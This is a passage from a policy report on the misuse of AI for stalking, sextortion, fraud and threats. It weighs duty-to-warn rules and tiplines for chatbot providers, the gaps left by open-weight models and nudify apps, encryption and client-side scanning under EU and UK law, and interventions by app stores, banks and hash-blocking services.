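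The comparison with therapists is imperfect because a therapist has training, knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while an AI provider may have only a few strange messages from someone whose identity it can't confirm. But the provider has an exact record of those messages and can ask trained staff to assess them. A duty to warn would be closer to a therapist's if it applied only after a human reviewer had confirmed a serious threat, rather than to every automated flag.

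Even a duty modelled on *Tarasoff* would leave out most blackmail and fraud, because *Tarasoff* concerns physical violence. It could cover more stalking cases than OpenAI's test does, because the danger would have to be serious but not necessarily imminent.

### Wrongful police visits

OpenAI has raised the objection that police may visit people who have done nothing illegal. Van Dort warns that a visit can startle someone and escalate into serious harm. The evidence a provider sends may also be incomplete. In the cases of Zhou and the detained Brazilian farmer, investigators reportedly received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

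The chatbot's replies can change what a user's message means. If a user types "yes, do that", the police need to know whether ChatGPT had suggested a murder plan or the next scene of a novel. Sending the relevant messages from both sides would help innocent users, and could also show whether the chatbot had encouraged a guilty user. The provider should include evidence against its suspicion, such as an earlier statement that the user was writing fiction.

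Police can sometimes start with the intended victim, as they did in Zhou's case. The victim can tell them whether the user has contacted her, knows where she lives or has been violent before. This makes a mistaken visit to the user less likely, but it would not work if the provider didn't know who the intended victim was.

### Chilled help-seeking

People may also stop confiding in chatbots if they fear a police visit. In September 2026, a Florida woman allegedly told Claude she was going to shoot up the local sheriff's office, and later that she had bought a gun. Anthropic's monitoring system flagged the messages, human reviewers assessed them, and the company alerted law enforcement. After her arrest, she told officers she used Claude like a "diary", according to Dellinger.

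Her explanation doesn't prove that she was harmless, and a message about a new gun is a good reason to investigate. But other people with violent thoughts might read about her arrest and decide not to mention theirs to anyone. Some of them might have accepted a chatbot's suggestion to call a crisis line or see a therapist.

The economist Griffin Edwards found some support for this concern in a 2014 comparison of US states' laws for therapists. He estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws increased homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided dangerous patients. One comparison of states is not conclusive, and people may treat a chatbot differently from a therapist, but the finding is a reason not to assume that more reporting always saves lives.

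A narrow, public threshold for reporting would reduce this fear. A provider could explain that it does not report people for anger, violent fiction or unwanted thoughts, and give examples of threats that it does report. Offenders could also learn from this what to leave out, but many, like Zhou, are not careful about what they type.

### Danger to the victim

Referral can also put the target at greater risk. A man who learns about a report may assume that his former partner made it, even if she never knew about his conversations. He may assume the same if he is banned and the notice mentions threats against her. A visit from the police or a message on a shared device could be especially dangerous for a woman who still lives with him.

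The police should contact the victim privately before they approach the user, if there is time. A domestic abuse specialist could help her decide where to stay and whether to seek a protection order. The provider could agree with the police on when to ban the user, and explain the ban without naming her. But when an attack may happen within hours, waiting for a specialist could be worse than acting at once.

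Direct warnings from AI companies would have other problems. The provider may know only the target's first name, or have an email address for an account that the offender can also open. An unexpected message saying that somebody wants to kill her could look like a scam. Police officers or a local support service can usually deliver the warning better, because they can speak to her in person and answer questions.

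Not giving a warning is also risky, because the victim may be about to meet the offender or give him her new address. The threshold formula from the discussion of false alarms can include the danger of retaliation, but only if the people deciding know enough about the victim's situation to estimate it. Her own account will often be the best evidence of that danger.

### Proposals in Canada and the United States

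After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers considered tougher rules for chatbots. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor, told the radio station 620 CKRM that the government could set a minimum standard for reporting users to the police. She thought the standard would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had, and that legislators would have to draft it narrowly to protect privacy.

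Others opposed using online-harms law for this purpose. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist (2026) argued against extending an earlier Canadian bill to chatbots. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy warned that forcing companies to monitor and report private conversations would raise concerns about privacy and constitutional rights. It wanted rules for how companies design their systems.

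The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. The bill would require chatbot services to be transparent about when they report users who intend to harm themselves or someone else (Government of Canada, 2026). Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* explains that companies would have to publish their policies and statistics but would have no duty to report individual cases.

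Publishing the policies would make it easier to compare companies and might embarrass one with an unusually high threshold. It would not help a particular victim if the company followed a published policy that excluded stalking without a threat of violence.

The bill would also require chatbots to interrupt conversations in which users express an intention to cause death or serious bodily harm, according to the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. The article argues that services would have to monitor everyone's conversations to find the dangerous ones. Large providers already scan for misuse, but a legal duty could lead smaller ones to start or large ones to scan more.

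Van Dort proposes a US tipline modelled on the one for child abuse material. Providers would have to report serious threats that their algorithms flag, and an independent group of experts would decide which cases to send to the police. People with no commercial interest in the provider would then make the difficult decisions, and they could judge all providers' reports by the same standard.

But a duty to report every flag would overwhelm the experts. In the earlier invented example, it would send the private conversations of about ten million innocent people to an outside organisation. If providers reported only the cases their own reviewers had confirmed, the experts could handle the number, but they would still miss any case that a reviewer wrongly dismissed.

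Legislators could reduce that problem by requiring providers to submit a small, anonymised sample of the threats they decided not to report. The experts could then check whether one company was dismissing cases that others would refer, and identify a user only if a case needed urgent action. To help with stalking and blackmail, the law would also have to let the experts consider serious harm that had already begun, and connect them with victim support services as well as the police.

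## Misuse that the main AI providers cannot see

Even a well-designed tipline would receive reports only of threats that providers had noticed. Some offenders' requests never reach a company that looks for misuse, and others reach several companies in pieces that each look harmless.

### Four gaps in a provider's view

Open-weight models leave the largest gap, because the developer never sees what people do with them on their own computers. Kelley and colleagues note that these models can also run with fewer restrictions than commercial ones. *AI and Online Safety*, a discussion paper from New Zealand's online safety organisation, Netsafe, reported in late 2024 that capable, uncensored models could already run on home hardware. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

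The second gap is nudify companies and other businesses that exist to make abusive images. They have no reason to report their own customers.

Ordinary business customers create another gap. A company that builds an app on someone else's model sends its users' requests through its own account, so the AI provider may not know which person wrote what. Some providers also agree not to store certain customers' conversations, such as those of a hospital that has to protect patients' records. Software can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider can't combine warning signs from several weeks or reread a conversation after a victim complains. The app's owner may have the missing records, so a provider could require its business customers to investigate reports from victims.

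Finally, an offender may split the work among several services, as Daniel would if he also cloned Luca's voice with another company's tool. OpenAI and Anthropic exchange tips about campaigns, but they have little reason to contact each other about a single ambiguous request. Maria could help the companies connect the text to the call, because she received both.

### How much misuse happens out of sight

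There seems to be no reliable public estimate of how much sextortion, harassment or fraud involves open-weight models, specialist tools or mainstream chatbots. The FBI's fraud figures and Thorn's sextortion survey record whether victims thought AI was involved, but not what kind of tool the offender used, which most victims would have no way of knowing.

The best evidence on fraud suggests that scammers use mainstream tools. The scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI all used ChatGPT daily, although they could have chosen an unmonitored model.

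For sextortion, specialist tools probably matter more, since most large providers refuse to make fake nudes. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a research initiative of the American watchdog Campaign for Accountability, searched the two main app stores for apps that could easily undress women in photographs. The *TTP Report* (2026) says TTP found 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's in January. TTP estimated that the apps had more than 705 million downloads and $117 million in lifetime revenue, according to Business Today (2026).

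Those figures show that the tools are easy to get, but not how often people abuse them. They include every download, even by people who never used the app to undress anyone. They also leave out the use of websites and of models that people run at home.

The evidence is weakest for harassment. Court cases and news reports often name ChatGPT or Grok, but investigators can recognise a famous chatbot on an offender's phone more easily than text from an unknown model.

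### Whether monitoring just moves offenders elsewhere

Monitoring loses all its benefit only if every blocked offender finds an unmonitored tool that works just as well, so the common objection that offenders will switch tools doesn't show that monitoring is useless. Suppose a chatbot refuses to help 100 men find women who have cut off contact with them. If 60 of the men try another tool and 40 of those get what they want, 60 of the original 100 still get no help from AI, although some of them may find the women without it.

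The share of people who switch to another tool probably depends on the harm. Someone who wants a fake nude can find a nudify app with one search, and a scammer who needs a translation also has many alternatives. But a man who asks late one night where his former girlfriend lives may not bother to set up a model on his own computer, and he may feel differently the next day.

Google removed 31 nudify apps from its store after TTP's January report. In April, TTP found 18 such apps in Apple's store and 20 in Google's, with 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue between them, according to Android Authority (2026). There were far fewer apps than in January, but they averaged about 13 million downloads each, up from 7 million. TTP may have searched differently each time, which could explain part of the fall in the number of apps. It is also unclear from the totals whether people who lost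 one app moved to another.

A better test would use the period when Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Researchers could check whether visits to nudify sites rose more in those two countries than in neighbouring ones, and then whether victims' reports changed. Until someone does this kind of study, it is unproven whether monitoring only moves offenders elsewhere or makes most of them give up.

### What end-to-end encryption hides

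With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles a message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it, so the messaging company can't see the text and pictures it carries. If Daniel sends his message through such an app, the company can't see that he claims to be Luca or asks for rent.

The messaging company may still see that a new account has contacted one person, and when, though some apps collect very little of this information. Maria can also report the message, which sends the company a readable copy from her phone. Encryption in the messaging app doesn't hide Daniel's earlier request to the chatbot, because the AI provider's systems have to process his words to answer.

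Encryption has probably reduced the number of reports about child abuse. Coffren says that NCMEC received 36.2 million CyberTipline reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a new way of bundling reports about viral content, but the adjusted total still fell by 7 million. NCMEC attributes that drop to encryption on several platforms and to a handful of companies that reported less. It does not say how much each contributed, and fewer reports do not mean that offenders abused fewer children.

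### The argument over scanning on the device

Client-side scanning is a way around encryption that checks content on the phone before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. Supporters say this could find abuse without giving the messaging company access to everyone's conversations. The IWF argued in November 2025 that matching known images is effective, is already in use and protects privacy, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community.

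The same digest cites a 2021 paper in which cryptography and security researchers argued that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. People who have done nothing suspicious would carry software that inspects their messages. A government could later demand that the software look for other things, such as banned political material. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the scanning proposals, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning shortly before a December 2026 meeting of EU governments.

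Software that matches known images makes relatively few mistakes, but finding new fakes or grooming requires a classifier, which again raises the problem of false alarms. If an app carried 10 billion messages a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would produce 100,000 false alarms a day.

The case for warnings that stay on the phone is much stronger than the case for automatic reports to a company or the police. A mistaken warning does little harm, but a report could expose a teenager's private photograph or a parent's picture of a child in the bath.

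### The EU's position

EU law currently lets messaging services choose to scan for child sexual abuse material and grooming, but not in end-to-end encrypted messages. The previous rules lapsed on April 3, 2026. On July 23, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, approved a replacement that lasts until April 3, 2028, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026).

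Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced on April 4 that they would keep scanning for abuse material despite the gap between the two laws, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. If they did, the number of missing reports was probably much lower than the EPP Group, the European Parliament's main centre-right group, claimed. It said that companies had been legally barred from flagging abuse material and that as many as 55,000 reports a day went missing.

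Negotiators are still working on permanent rules, which critics call "Chat Control". The European Commission's original 2022 proposal covered encrypted messages, but negotiators have provisionally excluded them and now disagree mainly about unencrypted ones. At least nine governments want services to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, according to the anoni.net digest. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament wants to allow searches only of particular users and with a judge's permission. Parliament also wants to limit the searches to known images.

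If someone is blackmailing a teenager with a new fake picture, a search for known images would miss it. A search for grooming might detect the conversation, but only by scanning many innocent ones as well. Under Parliament's approach, somebody would first have to suspect the offender, most likely because the teenager had reported him.

The negotiators had planned to finish on December 8, 2026, but important points were still unresolved on December 2, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). None of the proposals covers stalking, fraud or the blackmail of adults.

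### The UK's position

Ofcom can order a service to scan for child sexual abuse material by issuing a Technology Notice, which can also require the service to develop new technology. Ofcom or its appointee must first accredit the scanning technology against the government's minimum standards of accuracy, according to Ofcom's *Consultation*. On May 8, 2026, Ofcom published guidance on using this power (A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety* (2026)), but the guidance is not itself an order to scan.

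The IWF wants Ofcom to make full use of the power, including on encrypted services. Index on Censorship's *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) argues that such notices would effectively end access to end-to-end encrypted messaging in the UK and violate the rights to privacy and free expression.

The UK government has since proposed a different kind of scanning. On September 9, 2026, it announced that it would prepare a law to make it impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images on their devices. According to the government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), the filters would be on by default and cover the camera and other companies' apps, and adults would have to prove their age to turn them off. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* that child safety groups support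 the plan, while privacy experts warn that it involves scanning.

This could prevent many cases in which a blackmailer persuades a boy to send a real nude. It would do less against generated images, because an adult offender can make the fake on his own device from an ordinary photograph. The filter might stop the boy from seeing the picture, but he would still receive the threat that came with it.

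### Other places to intervene

Other companies can act even if the AI provider and the messaging platform see nothing useful.

| Point of intervention | What it sees | Can it help a single victim? |
|---|---|---|
| App store | An app's adverts, description and features | Indirectly, by making the tool harder to get |
| Hosting service | A website, its owner's account and complaints about it | Indirectly, by taking the site offline |
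| Payment company | Who pays a nudify business | Indirectly, by cutting off its income |
| Court | Evidence about the business and its victims | Yes, if the victim can sue, but usually after the harm |
| Recipient's device | The message or image that arrives | Yes, before the victim responds |
| Bank | The payer, recipient, amount and timing | Yes, before the money leaves |
| Take It Down or StopNCII | The hash of an image | Yes, on participating services |

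### App stores, hosts and payment companies

Apple and Google both ban nudify apps, but Campaign for Accountability's second *TTP Report* (2026) found that their stores sometimes led users to them through adverts and suggested searches. About 40% of the apps in TTP's search results could show women nude or scantily clad. After inquiries about the report, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

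App removals are the main result anyone has measured here. They show that the stores could find these apps once someone pointed them out, but not how many fewer fakes people made. A store can test whether an app will undress a person in a photograph without knowing about any particular victim.

Most of the 85 nudify websites that Indicator studied relied on infrastructure from Google, Amazon and Cloudflare, according to RTÉ. Indicator estimated that 18 of them made between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in six months. Even at the lower figure, their operators would probably pay to move to another host. Indicator found that the sites remained profitable despite crackdowns.

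Payment companies can make it less worthwhile for a site to move to a new address, because the site still has to collect money. Apple and Google also have some of this power, since they typically take up to 30% of in-app purchases. Cutting off payments would not affect free tools or models that people run at home. Its effect on the number of victims is unclear.

### Suing and banning nudify businesses

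San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in July 2026 (Tate (2026), in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). RTÉ reported that Meta had announced a lawsuit against the Hong Kong company behind the app Crush AI. Meta said the company had repeatedly evaded its rules to advertise.

Minnesota went further on August 1, 2026, when it banned apps and websites that let people make these images. Companies face fines of $500,000 per violation, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Victims can also sue the provider (Sunil, *New Minnesota law bans AI 'nudification' apps*, 2026). This helps with one-to-one harm because a woman can sue even if only one person has seen the fake. But she has to know which tool made it, and an anonymous company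 abroad may ignore the judgment.

A judge refused xAI's request to block the law, but the law may still face a constitutional challenge. Masnick argues in *nudification*, on the blog Techdirt, that the law is too broad because it covers pictures of the inner thigh and doesn't require that the person in the image refused consent. He says the judge relied on the fact that xAI waited almost three months to sue, which leaves the free-speech question open.

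### Warnings and payment delays

A warning on the recipient's phone can work even when there is only one victim and one message. It can also work in an encrypted app, because the phone has already decrypted the text. Maria might see a warning that someone claiming to be a relative is writing from a new number, with a suggestion to call Luca on his old one. The phone can show this warning without determining whether AI wrote the message.

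There is little evidence that people obey such warnings, and *Beyond Detection* did not test whether they do. Maria can easily check the story, but the victim of a long romance scam may trust the scammer more than a warning on her phone. A fair trial would randomly assign warnings and count how many people still paid.

A bank sees less of what is happening but can stop the money. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. A delay gives Maria time to reach her son and inconveniences an honest customer much less than a refusal would, so a bank can justify it on fairly weak evidence. The retired physician in Heiding and Lermen's phishing study avoided a loss because his bank declined a payment, but one case can't show how often this works.

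Payment delays are less suitable for sextortion. Coffren lists Cash App, PayPal and Apple Pay among the services blackmailers typically use, and some ask for gift cards, which a teenager can buy without making a bank transfer. A delay could also frighten a victim whose blackmailer has started a countdown, so the message saying that the payment is under review should also say where to get help.

### Blocking an image before it spreads

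StopNCII offers adults the same kind of hash-based blocking that NCMEC's Take It Down service offers to people who were under 18 in the picture. A victim can use these services before the offender has published anything. The threat may also weaken once they know that the picture is less likely to appear on a major platform.

More than a dozen platforms take part in Take It Down, but they check only their public, unencrypted services, according to Coffren. Take It Down would not stop a blackmailer from sending a fake image to the victim's mother in an encrypted chat. The victim also needs a copy of the image to hash, and may not have one if the blackmailer has only described it.

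Regulation can bring in more companies. In September 2026 Ofcom opened an enforcement programme aimed at adult and instant messaging services. According to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom says it has engaged with 25 services it considers high risk; several are adopting StopNCII's hashes, and several others have blocked UK users. Both responses could reduce exposure in the UK, but people elsewhere can still see a picture on a service that blocks UK users.

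Demand for this kind of help is growing. Report Remove, the IWF's service for children in the UK, received 19 sextortion reports in 2022 and 394 in 2025, according to the UK government. These figures measure how many victims asked for help, not how many pictures stayed offline. Many blackmailers never publish the image, so its absence from a platform is weak evidence that a hash worked. Platforms could provide better evidence by publishing how many uploads they blocked because of a victim's hash.
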